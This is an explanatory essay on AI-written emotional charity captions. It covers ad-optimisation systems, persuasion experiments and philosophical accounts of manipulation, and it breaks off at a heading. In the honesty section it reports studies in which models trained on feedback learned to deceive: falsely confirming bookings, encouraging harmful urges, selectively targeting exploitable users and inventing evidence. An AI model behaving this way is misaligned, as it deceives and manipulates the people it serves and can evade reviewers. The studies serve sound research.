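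AdLlama and Adobe's model both learn from how whole audiences react. *PVP* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead provides data for fitting a picture to one person's psychology. It pairs 596 pieces of advice, such as "Do not smoke", with 28,454 pictures found or generated to support them. The pictures follow nine strategies. One shows that many other people already follow the advice. The other eight show good or bad effects on the viewer's feelings, on other people's feelings, on how others see the viewer, or on something else, such as health or money.

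In the study, 2,521 people in South Korea rated how strongly the pictures motivated them, from 0 to 10, and filled in questionnaires about their personality and values. Pictures of the bad feelings viewers might have if they ignored the advice scored highest, averaging 5.83. Pictures of the bad impression viewers might make on others scored lowest, at 3.73. Caption D resembles the top-rated strategy because it suggests how the reader will feel after doing nothing. Overall, though, positive strategies scored higher than negative ones.

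Kim and colleagues found that information about a viewer did little to help a model predict how persuasive that person would rate a picture. The rank correlation between predicted and real ratings was 0.25 when the model had the person's values and 0.23 when it had no information about the person. Adding personality scores did not improve the correlation. The researchers also trained a model to describe a persuasive picture for a given person. Its descriptions scored slightly higher than GPT-4o's (4.77 compared with 4.45), but the scores came from the researchers' own prediction model, which is a weak guide to what people think. These results are based on how persuasive people said a picture was, and they don't show whether personalised appeals actually work better.

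### Systems in use in 2026

Meta has since found a use for a reward model that is often wrong. Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, describe a system that lets live readers make the final choice:

1. A language model writes five variations of a human text.
2. A small ranking model, trained on the advertiser's past experiments, puts them in order.
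3. The language model sees the ranking and writes five more, trying to beat the current leader.
4. The ranking model orders all ten, and the best one goes to human reviewers. The system repeats these steps many times to build up a set of candidates.
5. The approved texts go live together. At first each gets the same number of views, and then the software shifts views towards those most likely to be the best.

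The main test compared 40 AI texts with the 10 human texts they were based on. The best AI text got 45.1 per cent more engagement, such as clicks, than the best human one. In two more tests, the leads were 46.7 and 36.2 per cent. The text that the ranking model placed first finished 43rd out of 50, but the model's top 30 included five of the six texts that beat every human one. A weak ranking model is good enough if it only has to get some strong candidates into the test.

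The comparison favours the AI, because the best of 40 texts will tend to beat the best of 10 even if the two groups are equally good. All of the top six were AI texts, but if the groups were equally good, that would still happen about a quarter of the time. The size of the AI's lead, and the fact that it appeared again in two further tests, are stronger evidence. Producing many candidates is also a practical advantage of using AI, since a charity can't easily pay someone to write 40 captions for a photograph. The invented charity found caption D in much the same way.

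The Chinese search company Baidu uses reinforcement learning to write ads, and no longer rewards clicks alone. Its system, described in *RELATE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), rewards ad texts for the predicted chance that a view will lead to a click and then to a result such as a purchase. It also rewards variety, relevance and accuracy, and penalises exaggerated or misleading claims. After the system went live, the rate at which views led to such results was 9.19 per cent higher than with Baidu's previous system.

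A second Baidu system, described in *INTERACTOR* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026), writes the longer descriptions under search ads. It combines predicted clicks with two checks by other language models, one for useful knowledge and one for agreement with the advertiser's web page. If a description fails, the model that wrote it gets an explanation and tries again. The system has been live since late May 2026 and serves more than 140,000 advertisers. In an online test, it increased advertising revenue.

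INTERACTOR's descriptions scored 0.872 out of 1 for agreement with the advertiser's page, compared with 0.634 and 0.724 for two earlier methods that also rewarded clicks and quality. Predicted clicks did not fall, so advertising can be more accurate without being less attractive. A check like this could reject caption C ("She will not survive another night without you") if the charity's page says the woman is safe. It would not reject caption D, which makes no claim that the page could contradict.

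### What the training does to honesty

A system that learns from people's reactions might also learn to lie to them. Several research groups have tested this by using other AI models to simulate the audience.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the booking system failed when the chatbot tried to book a ticket. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through. In another, users asked for support with harmful urges such as taking drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.

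The researchers then changed the second setting so that only 2 per cent of users were likely to reward bad advice. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while treating everyone else properly. AdLlama could not do this, because it does not write for individual readers. A caption system that knew each reader's history might learn to save caption D for people who respond to guilt, and a reviewer who checked a random sample of its captions could easily miss this.

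Williams and colleagues also tried removing harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking test, this stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but it began to talk people out of travelling. A charity could have the same problem with captions. If it filters out false statements such as caption C but keeps rewarding clicks, training can still push the system towards caption D.

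These simulated users were unusually easy to exploit, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used tasks closer to caption writing. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people, who compared two texts at a time and said which they preferred and why. The models then trained on the winning texts and, in one version of the experiment, also on the audience's explanations.

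Another model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for problems before and after training. The table gives the percentage of texts with each problem in the version that used the explanations.

| Task | Problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresenting the product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections | Disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
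| Elections | Populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Social media | Disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Social media | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten figures got worse, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. Some of the changes were small errors that made a text more vivid. One sales pitch described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. A post about a bombing reported 80 deaths, while the news article said at least 78.

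Most of the increases are modest. Qwen's misrepresentation rose from about 9 pitches in 1,000 to 13, and the training barely improved its sales. Llama's social media posts became more popular with the simulated audience while their disinformation fell, so winning an audience does not always require more falsehoods. In the one case that El and Zou tested with real people, participants also preferred the trained Llama's sales text, choosing it in 520 of 925 comparisons. This result does not show that the false details caused the preference.

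Fixing the facts makes it easier to study whether dishonesty is what persuades people. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. A small model played the prosecutor, with a set list of evidence, and a larger one played a juror. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how far it moved the juror towards a conviction. When the juror initially put the chance of conviction at only 10 per cent, the prosecutor went from inventing about one piece of evidence per trial to more than six.

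Wei, Desai and colleagues then compared 8,800 of these exchanges to see which tactics were associated with the largest changes in the juror's belief. Inventing evidence, distorting it and pressing the juror to change their mind were among the most effective, but logical argument was also effective. The reward did not favor either kind of tactic, so training could settle on whichever was easiest to find. The same would apply to captions B and D if they brought in equal numbers of clicks.

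Not all of the inventions were deliberate. When the researchers asked the prosecutor model whether a false claim was true, it often said yes, especially when asked mid-trial. Versions with more training in persuasion were worse at spotting the same false claims. A caption writer trained this way might produce caption C and then, if the charity asked, confirm that the woman was in danger.

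## Do emotional and AI-written appeals change minds or behaviour?

Clicks don't reliably show whether a caption changed anyone's mind or raised money. Experiments that measure these outcomes have mostly used charity appeals, written arguments and online conversations. Only a few have tested a picture and its text together.

### Matching the words to the picture

Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Donors give more when photos and words match in emotional tone* describes a series of experiments by Alexander Genevsky, a marketing researcher in Rotterdam, and four colleagues. Participants saw charity requests that paired a photograph of someone smiling or in distress with a message that was either hopeful ("Your donation can ensure a healthy future for thousands") or urgent ("Your donations can save thousands from death by starvation"). They then chose how much of a small budget to donate. In some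 experiments the money was hypothetical, and in others people had a real $10 and kept whatever they didn't give.

People gave more when the picture and the message had the same emotional tone, which psychologists call affective congruence. A sad face raised more with the urgent message than with the hopeful one. People also said they felt more positive about matched requests, even when both parts were negative. Some participants made their choices in a brain scanner. For them, matched requests produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, and that activity predicted larger donations.

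Wu (2025), in *Replication of Study affective congruence & donation by Genevsky et al*, gives figures for two of the original experiments. In the first, 56 university students in a laboratory gave about 42 cents more, on average, when the picture and message matched, an effect size of about 0.47, which is conventionally considered medium. In an online version, the effect size was 0.27.

Wu repeated the first experiment online with 51 people, using the original pictures and messages. Each person made up to 48 decisions, one of which was picked at random to count for real money. This time the match made no reliable difference (p = 0.55). Wu's model estimates imply that matched requests raised only about 2 cents more than mismatched ones, give or take 7 cents, when the average donation was around $4.30. Wu's discussion gives the effect size as 0.26, which would agree with the original online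 result, but Wu's calculation gives 0.026.

Wu's participants had $6 instead of the other experiment's $10, and two seconds to choose instead of one. They also seem to have paid little attention to the appeals. In half of the decisions, people gave within about 10 cents of the amount the model predicted for them, so many had probably settled on a sum and repeated it. That makes the experiment a poor test of which appeals work best, though many people who scroll past a charity's post aren't paying much attention either.

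Other evidence favours matching. *Request framing moderates the influence of affective images on charitable giving*, an earlier manuscript by Knutson, Yoon and Genevsky, reported six studies and a combined analysis in which matched requests raised the most. All three also worked on the later paper, which may include some of the same experiments, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence. A different team, Pham and Septianto (2019), also found in *A smile* that combining the right image with the right kind of message could help a charity raise more. Matching probably helps, but the gain could be very small for people reading online.

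Whether an appeal is hopeful or grim seems to matter less in itself. *Most efficient message framing to promote charitable giving*, a research review for charities, cites an analysis of 27 studies that found no significant difference in giving when messages stressed gains.

The flood photograph is sad, so a cheerful caption would clash with it. Captions B ("The water took her children's beds. £10 buys dry bedding.") and C ("She will not survive another night without you.") both fit, but only B is true. A vision-language model could easily match captions to the photograph's tone, since models are good at judging whether a picture is pleasant or unpleasant. But tone alone gives no reason to choose B over C. Rotterdam School of Management (2025) advises charities to ask a small panel whether an appeal feels right before publishing it, and caption C might well pass that test.

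### Does more feeling mean more giving?

The best-known evidence for emotional appeals is a 2007 experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic. An appeal with a photograph of Rokia, a girl living in poverty in Mali, raised considerably more than one that gave the number of people in need, according to *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*. Fundraisers have long taken this to mean that showing one person works better than giving a statistic. The result is now in doubt. *Most efficient message framing to promote charitable giving* notes that a replication published in 2023 failed to find the effect.

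Putting people in a good mood doesn't reliably make them more generous either. In *Get the happiness out*, an online experiment, positive emotions unrelated to the appeal did not significantly affect whether people donated. Nearly everyone was already willing to give, so there was little room for an increase. There was some evidence that the emotions affected how people divided their donations. If a feeling does help a particular charity, it may need to be about that charity's cause.

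*Most efficient message framing to promote charitable giving* also summarises a much larger body of research, more than 1,300 studies. Four things tended to increase donations: presenting the gift as helping one individual, letting people see others being generous, explaining what the donation achieves, and making the gift tax-deductible or telling people that it is. The review recommends saying what a given amount buys and what difference that makes. Caption B nearly does this, and it is also about one family. A charity that followed this advice could therefore end up with a caption that is both sad and informative, and if it worked, nobody could tell from the donations whether the sadness or the information was responsible.

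### Emotional wording and weak arguments

To separate the effect of emotion from that of information, researchers need texts with the same content but different amounts of emotion, which AI models can easily produce. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (Chen and Eger, 2025) started with 250 pairs of arguments in English and German, from sources such as parliamentary debates and an online debating site. Both arguments in a pair took the same side, but one was more emotional. GPT-4o then wrote a calmer version of the emotional argument and a more emotional version of the calm one. Readers who checked a sample rated the rewrites 4.5 out of 5 for keeping the original content.

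Five people judged each pair, saying which argument was more convincing or calling it a tie. They also judged the pair with one argument rewritten, then the other, then both. Chen and Eger counted emotion as helping an argument if it did worse when it became calmer, and as hurting it if it did better. People never compared two versions of the same argument, because they might then have answered according to whether they think emotion *should* count.

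The ranking didn't change in 54 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the source. When it did change, whether emotion helped or hurt depended on the kind of argument. In the parliamentary debates, emotion helped more often than it hurt, by an average of 8 percentage points. On the debating site, it helped and hurt about equally often. In a German collection of arguments about health, law, finance and politics, it hurt in 30 per cent of cases and helped in only 14 per cent. Chen and Eger suggest that many of those topics call for factual evidence.

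An unchanged ranking doesn't prove that emotion had no effect, since an argument can become weaker and still beat its rival. Also, under this counting method, if someone preferred the emotional argument at first, toning it down could only leave the ranking unchanged or count in emotion's favour. People who changed their answers out of carelessness would therefore make emotion look helpful in these cases. Such changes may explain part of the 8-point advantage in political debates.

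A second study, *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025), used 200 short arguments from teaching materials, each containing one of five common fallacies, such as claiming something is true because many people believe it. AI models wrote four emotional versions of each argument by adding a personal story, describing a scene to imagine or swapping in loaded words. For example, one argument was that being overweight shortens people's lives because it is unhealthy. An emotional version added "sadly", "heartbreakingly" and "tragically" but kept the circular reasoning.

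Three readers judged each argument. They named the fallacy, if they saw one, named the emotion they felt most strongly, and rated how convincing the argument was from 1 to 5. All the readers had some higher education, and they averaged 3.8 out of 5 on a practice quiz about fallacies.

Emotional wording made the readers worse at identifying the type of fallacy. Their F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.56 to about 0.48, a relative drop of 14.5 per cent. They judged about 91 per cent of the original arguments to be fallacious and about 86 per cent of the emotional ones. Yet they found the emotional arguments only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing, a very small difference.

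Emotional wording may still be a concern even though it barely persuaded anyone here, because these were textbook examples of bad reasoning and 59 per cent of all the ratings were the lowest possible. The average also obscures a large difference in ratings. When readers found no fallacy in an argument, they rated it about one standard deviation more convincing than when they found one. If emotional wording makes readers miss the fallacy in five more arguments out of every hundred, and each of those gains one standard deviation, the average rises by 0.05, which is close to what Chen and colleagues found. The tiny average effect could therefore mean that a few readers were misled while most were unaffected.

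This calculation assumes that people find an argument convincing because they miss its flaw. They may instead miss the flaw because they already like the conclusion and look less hard for problems. The drop in F1 still matters, because rational persuasion depends on people being able to reject bad reasons. Overlooking the flaw in a silly argument may do no harm, because the conclusion is silly too, but the same mistake could be expensive when a reasonable-sounding appeal asks for money.

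Readers' emotions also seemed to affect how well they named fallacies. They did best when an argument made them feel enjoyment (an F1 score of 0.53) and worst when they felt sadness (0.34) or fear (0.28), compared with 0.44 when they felt nothing in particular. All three emotions went with higher convincingness ratings. Chen and colleagues suggest that enjoyment may make people more open to an argument without stopping them from thinking about it, while fear and sadness interfere with that thinking. The readers reported these emotions themselves, though, so it's also possible that the arguments that frightened people had fallacies that were harder to spot.

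The wording may have influenced readers more than their feelings did. Readers reported an emotion in only about half of their judgements, and in 74 per cent of cases in a preliminary test, people identified an emotion other than the model's target. Swapping in loaded words was the most damaging method for three of the four models, and it changed the length of the text least. Caption writers can use that method even in ten words.

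The size of the drop is uncertain for two reasons. The study included no sound arguments, so it can't show whether readers became worse at telling good reasoning from bad or just less willing to call an emotional text fallacious. And in the preliminary test, the models kept the original fallacy in only 89 per cent of their rewrites. The main study used the models and methods that had kept it most reliably, but some readers who found no fallacy may still have been right because the rewrite had removed it.

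Asking a model for an emotional argument can also change how certain it sounds. *Mind What You Ask For* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025) compared arguments by twelve models on topics such as the death penalty and climate change. When the prompt asked for emotional arguments, the models used more words for anxiety and sadness, but also more words expressing certainty and more all-or-nothing words. Words for anger were more common in the arguments that were meant to be rational. The study did not measure whether the arguments persuaded people, but its findings raise a problem for studies that do. If an emotional text persuades people, the reason may be its certain tone. For example, "She will not survive another night without you" is both frightening and certain.

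Caption D ("Would you leave her there?") relies on the false premise that not donating amounts to leaving the woman in the flooded house. The caption doesn't look like an argument, and because it never states the premise, nobody has to defend it. The fallacy study didn't test unstated premises like this one. If guilt affects reasoning in the way sadness and fear seem to, a reader who feels guilty would be less likely to notice the premise.

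### Donation appeals written by AI

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) comes closest to testing AI captions. It used appeals for six real cancer research charities in the United States. The appeals were laid out to look like posts on X and had a limit of 280 characters, and the AI versions were about 36 words long. The first experiment had 658 American participants and the second had 642.

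Each participant saw six posts on one page, three by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and three by people, and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. They didn't know whether AI or a person had written each post, which matters because other studies have found that readers think less of a text once they learn that AI wrote it. The human writers in the first experiment were 16 students and graduates with training in behavioural science. In the second, 164 members of the public wrote the posts, with a $10 prize for each of the ten most successful writers.

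AI posts brought in slightly more money than human posts in both experiments. In the first, the average AI post received 14.2 per cent of a reader's bonus and the average human post 12.7 per cent. In the second, they received 13.3 and 10.5 per cent. Each reader had only 10 cents to divide, so the gaps were less than a third of a cent per post. Readers also clicked "like" more often on the AI posts and rated them as more persuasive.

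These results don't show that AI makes people more generous. The six charities were competing for the same 10 cents, so some of the extra money for AI posts may have come from the human posts beside them, though this might not matter to a charity that only wants to do better than its rivals. Participants were also giving away the researchers' money, and people may be more careful with their own. None of the writers was a professional fundraiser, whereas a larger charity would probably employ one.

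Caffier and colleagues also tested personalisation. They sorted readers into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religion, and showed each reader generic posts, posts written for their own group, and posts written for people unlike them. For instance, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post aimed at young, non-religious, left-leaning women.

In the first experiment, personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones, and falsely personalised posts raised less. In the second, personalised posts received 13.7 per cent of the bonus, compared with 11.1 per cent for generic posts and 11.0 per cent for falsely personalised ones. In both experiments, readers found the AI posts less persuasive when they were aimed at the wrong group, so people noticed the mismatch even in the second experiment, where falsely personalised posts raised about as much as generic ones.

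It isn't clear why the AI posts did better. They used more positive and moral language than the human ones, longer words and a wider vocabulary, and they were harder to read. There was no significant difference in negative language, so GPT-4.5 didn't do better by writing sadder appeals. Both the human writers and the model were instructed to avoid false claims, which would have allowed something like caption B but ruled out caption C. The experiments therefore don't show how much a charity would gain by lying.

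### What persuades people in a conversation

The strongest evidence that AI can persuade comes from conversations, where the number of facts seems to matter more than emotional style. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI model, and rated it again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted about 14 minutes. The models included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, and were instructed to persuade by providing information.

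The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions, compared with a chat on an unrelated topic.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
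| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but the improvement in their results was too small to be statistically reliable.

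Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages made much more difference. Without limits, it wrote an average of 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI wait as long as a person would and told it to write about 51 words at a time, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

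The limits cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across groups of people and AI models, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. That figure comes from comparing only 13 groups, and the limits changed the length and speed of the messages as well as the number of claims. But when Hackenburg and colleagues considered the numbers of claims and words together, the number of claims was more closely related to persuasion. The people who talked to the limited AI also rated its arguments weaker and said they had learned less. Their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell about half as far.

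Hackenburg and colleagues never told an AI to argue emotionally, so they didn't test facts against feelings directly. The human persuaders offer a rough comparison. In 71 per cent of their conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI beat them by 6 points. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and people who are good at telling stories may differ in other ways from people who are good with facts.

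More information did not necessarily leave people better informed. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether the other person felt lied to (0.05), and false claims made people feel they had learned something as often as true claims did. Readers of caption C would probably be no better at spotting the lie.

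### From opinions to donations

The fourth experiment measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and had them compete with Claude Opus 4.6. After a text conversation with either a canvasser or the AI, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers instructed the AI to offer concrete facts about what a donation would achieve.

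People who talked to the AI gave about 21p more than those who had an unrelated chat, while those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more. The AI's effect was more than three times the canvasser's. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, but most of its advantage came from larger donations.

Facts alone may not explain why people gave money. People rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven kinds of influence the researchers asked about, including stirring up emotion and making them think they would regret not giving. The largest differences were in getting people to plan how they would act and in leading them from small commitments to bigger ones. These ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been persuaded, but they suggest that the AI combined its facts with a good deal of emotion and pressure, or at least that people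 experienced it that way.

Getting people to act may also require different methods from changing their opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which conversations full of information, which are good at changing opinions, were less effective at prompting political action. They chose facts about the impact of a donation because these had been effective at prompting action in the same research. Caption B includes the same kind of fact, what £10 will buy.

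Most of the effects faded. Between five and ten months later, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points among people who took part again, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

### What this means for captions

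A caption is much shorter than any of these conversations and can't reply, so we can only infer how the results apply to captions. Some conclusions still seem more likely than others.

One is that AI should lose most of its advantage over skilled people. The AI made nearly six factual claims per message without limits and about two with them. Caption B, which has no follow-up message, also makes two claims, that the children's beds are gone and that £10 buys dry bedding. If AI is so persuasive because of the number of claims it makes, an AI caption should be about as persuasive as one by a good human writer. The small lead of the AI posts in the experiments by Caffier and colleagues fits this, especially since the human writers were amateurs.

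Even the limited AI exchanged about six messages with each person and could respond to what they said, which a caption can't do. Someone who doubts that £10 is enough for bedding can ask a chatbot, which might have a good answer, but if they have that doubt while reading caption B, they will probably just scroll on. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, whereas a charity's post competes for attention with everything else on the screen.

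Emotion might therefore matter more in a caption than in a long discussion. A caption has room for only one or two facts, so much of its effect has to come from which facts the writer includes and how they are worded. A stirring phrase may also make someone stop scrolling, and Youngmann and colleagues' rewritten health ads were more stirring than the originals and got more clicks. But this is a guess about the relative importance of emotion. Even if it is right, the effect of any single caption could be small, and Wu's replication is a reason to doubt that it is large.

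AI has other advantages that don't depend on length. It can write dozens of captions to test, and AdLlama's gain in clicks suggests that training can improve results even when a text is too short for a long list of facts. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how many people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. A charity that reaches a million people may care about an effect far too small to detect in an experiment with 51 participants.

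A caption can also be just the first step in persuading someone. Caption D could make a reader feel guilty enough to visit the charity's website, where a chatbot could supply the facts about bedding and pumps. Most of the effect would come from the chatbot, but the reader would be there because of the caption, so an experiment would need to test the two together.

Finally, the fading of these effects protects readers from captions less than it might seem. Political persuasion has to last until people vote, but the feeling created by a charity appeal only has to last until the reader pays, even if they regret giving the £10 the next morning.

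## When is an emotional caption manipulation, and when is that wrong?

Philosophers have tried to define manipulation by how an influence works or why someone chose to use it. Donors who regret a gift may feel manipulated, but regret is a poor test because people sometimes regret gifts they made for good reasons, and some victims of manipulation never find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, revised in March 2026, treats the definition separately from the question of when manipulation is wrong. Allen Wood gave a good reason to separate them. If "manipulation" simply meant "wrongful influence", calling a caption manipulative could not explain what was wrong with it.

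The main definitions of manipulation classify the flood captions differently, particularly caption D. Caption A only describes the woman in the doorway, B mentions the lost beds and the £10, C falsely says that she will die without the reader's help, and D reads, "Would you leave her there?"

No philosopher has discussed these captions, so the verdicts below are inferences from the definitions.

| Manipulation is influence that... | A | B | C | D |
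|---|---|---|---|---|
| bypasses reasoning altogether | No | No | No | No |
| works by any non-rational means | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| stays hidden from the reader | No | No | Yes | Depends on what has to be hidden |
| tricks the reader into a faulty belief or feeling | No | No | Yes | Yes, unless the guilt is deserved |
| puts pressure on the reader | No | No | Slightly | Slightly |
| someone chose without caring whether it gives reasons | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Yes | Yes |

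### Bypassing reason

If manipulation bypasses reason, it clearly differs from rational persuasion. The clearest example is an imaginary message that flashes on a cinema screen too fast to notice and makes people go out to buy a cola. It would change their behaviour without giving them anything to think about. Real subliminal advertising probably does not work like this.

None of the captions does either. A reader of caption D has to understand the question, picture the woman and decide whether to click. Most everyday manipulation, such as flattery or nagging, also leaves people thinking, so a strict definition excludes nearly everything people complain about.

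A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives an example much like caption D, in which someone uses generative AI to guilt-trip people into giving to a charity. But this version also includes caption B, which persuades partly through sadness, and harmless behaviour such as dressing up for a job interview. It even includes some moral arguments, such as asking people to imagine how they would feel if someone treated them the same way.

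Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a manipulator who uses only good reasons. A man plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months, and he spends that time winning her trust with sound advice and true information that she can easily check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Her reasoning worked perfectly and she had good grounds for trusting him, but Gorin thinks he was manipulating her all along. If so, a caption could be manipulative even if it informs readers and they think carefully about it.

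### When an emotion fits

The looser version wrongly treats emotion as the opposite of reason. Fear is an appropriate response to being in a burning house. It makes people look for the exits, and someone who felt none would not have grasped the danger. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) make the same point in *Online manipulation* about negative emotional reactions to injustice. An emotion is at fault only when it doesn't fit the facts, as when someone is terrified of a fire that is long out.

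People can therefore check an emotion against the facts, much as they check a belief. Sadness about the children's beds fits caption B because the water took them. The woman in caption C is safe, so fear for her life does not fit. An emotion can also be the right kind but too strong. Gorin describes officials who frighten the public before proposing a security law that would increase their own power. There may be some real danger, but frightened citizens are likely to give safety too much weight.

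Guilt is harder to check because it implies that the person has done something wrong. Readers of caption D have not abandoned the woman. But suppose that well-off people have a duty to help flood victims, and that one reader never does. Some guilt would then be appropriate, but caption D would make the reader feel guilty about leaving a woman in a flooded house, when the real failing is never giving to flood relief. The reader could make up for that failing by giving to any good relief charity, whereas guilt about the woman makes a gift to this charity now seem necessary.

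An emotion can fit the facts and still make people think less clearly. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on fallacies, readers who felt fear or sadness were the worst at naming what was wrong with an argument. Caption B could make readers justifiably sad and also less likely to ask whether £10 is a fair price for bedding. That is a reason to take care with sad captions, even when the sadness is justified.

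### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Manipulation in this sense includes deception and playing on someone's emotions without their realising it. The definition explains why people feel "played" when they discover they were manipulated. They learn that they had misunderstood their own motives.

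Caption C fits this definition. So would a system that identified readers prone to guilt and showed caption D only to them, since they could not tell why they were seeing it.

Open guilt trips are the main problem for this account. Jongepier and Klenk cite Anne Barnhill's observation that people can know someone is manipulating them into feeling guilty, and still feel guilty and act on it. Nagging is at least as obvious. Klenk adds the example of services that make cancelling so tiresome that customers give up, often knowing what the company is doing.

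Susser and colleagues suspect that in most such cases the manipulator tried to hide the strategy and failed. Once people know that someone is trying to influence them, they can take this into account like any other fact, so strictly speaking the manipulation has not succeeded. This may be true of a salesperson whose charm is too obvious. It is less convincing for caption D, where the guilt trip is barely hidden and readers may still feel guilty after recognising it.

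Caption D does hide how the charity chose it, because readers don't see that it beat three other captions in a test of clicks. Klenk points out that the definition is incomplete until we know what has to be hidden: the intended result, the psychological mechanism or how the message came about. If the intended result has to be hidden, caption D isn't manipulative, because everyone knows that charities want donations. If how the message came about has to be hidden, caption D is manipulative, but so is any caption that AI wrote without the charity saying so, even caption A.

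Klenk also objects on moral grounds to defining manipulation as hidden. Under that definition, exposing manipulation ends it, which can lead people to tell the public to be more alert when the better remedy may be to stop the manipulators.

### Trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle's account handles open guilt trips better. In 1996, he proposed that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it does not suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, by dwelling on something that matters less to the decision. On this account, an open guilt trip is manipulative if the guilt is undeserved or excessive.

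This account can also cover appeals that contain no lies. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) discusses the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American presidential election, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion and suggested that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. Noggle finds nothing obviously deceptive in this appeal to fear, although people often cite it as a classic case of manipulation. By his 1996 standard, whether the advertisement was manipulative would depend on how much fear of Goldwater was reasonable.

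Whether caption D is manipulative depends partly on whose standards count. Noggle's 1996 account used the manipulator's own standards, so a fundraiser who sincerely believed that anyone who scrolls past is abandoning the woman would not be manipulating readers with caption D. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, ask whether the feeling the caption provokes really is faulty, so the fundraiser's sincerity makes no difference.

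Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives several examples of manipulation without trickery. In one, a man who hates drinking finds a cheap room in a fraternity house and feels that he has to drink with the others to keep it. He may be right about what would happen if he refused. In another, a politician makes sexist remarks to anger his opponents because their public anger, though appropriate, will win him votes.

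The fraternity example suggests that some manipulation is pressure, stronger than persuasion but weaker than coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced but takes the drug because refusing would be awkward. Few philosophers think that all manipulation works this way, since a lie can succeed without pressure.

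Caption D puts very little pressure on readers, because nobody will know that they scrolled past. If the charity sent them the same question every day for a month, it would be nagging. Joel Rudinow argued that pressure is manipulative only when someone aims it at a supposed weakness. On that view, caption D could be manipulative if the charity sends it to people it knows are prone to guilt, but not if the charity sends it to everyone.

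Most examples of manipulation involve trickery or pressure, and Noggle suggested in 2025 that both work by getting people to make mistakes. Trickery gives them a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement. For example, a reader might decide to give no more money this month and then donate after seeing caption D, just to stop feeling guilty.

Pressure probably does not always work like this. The man in the fraternity house might reasonably decide that a cheap room is worth some unwanted drinking. If so, he has not acted against his better judgement, but the others have still pressured him.

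### Indifference to reasons

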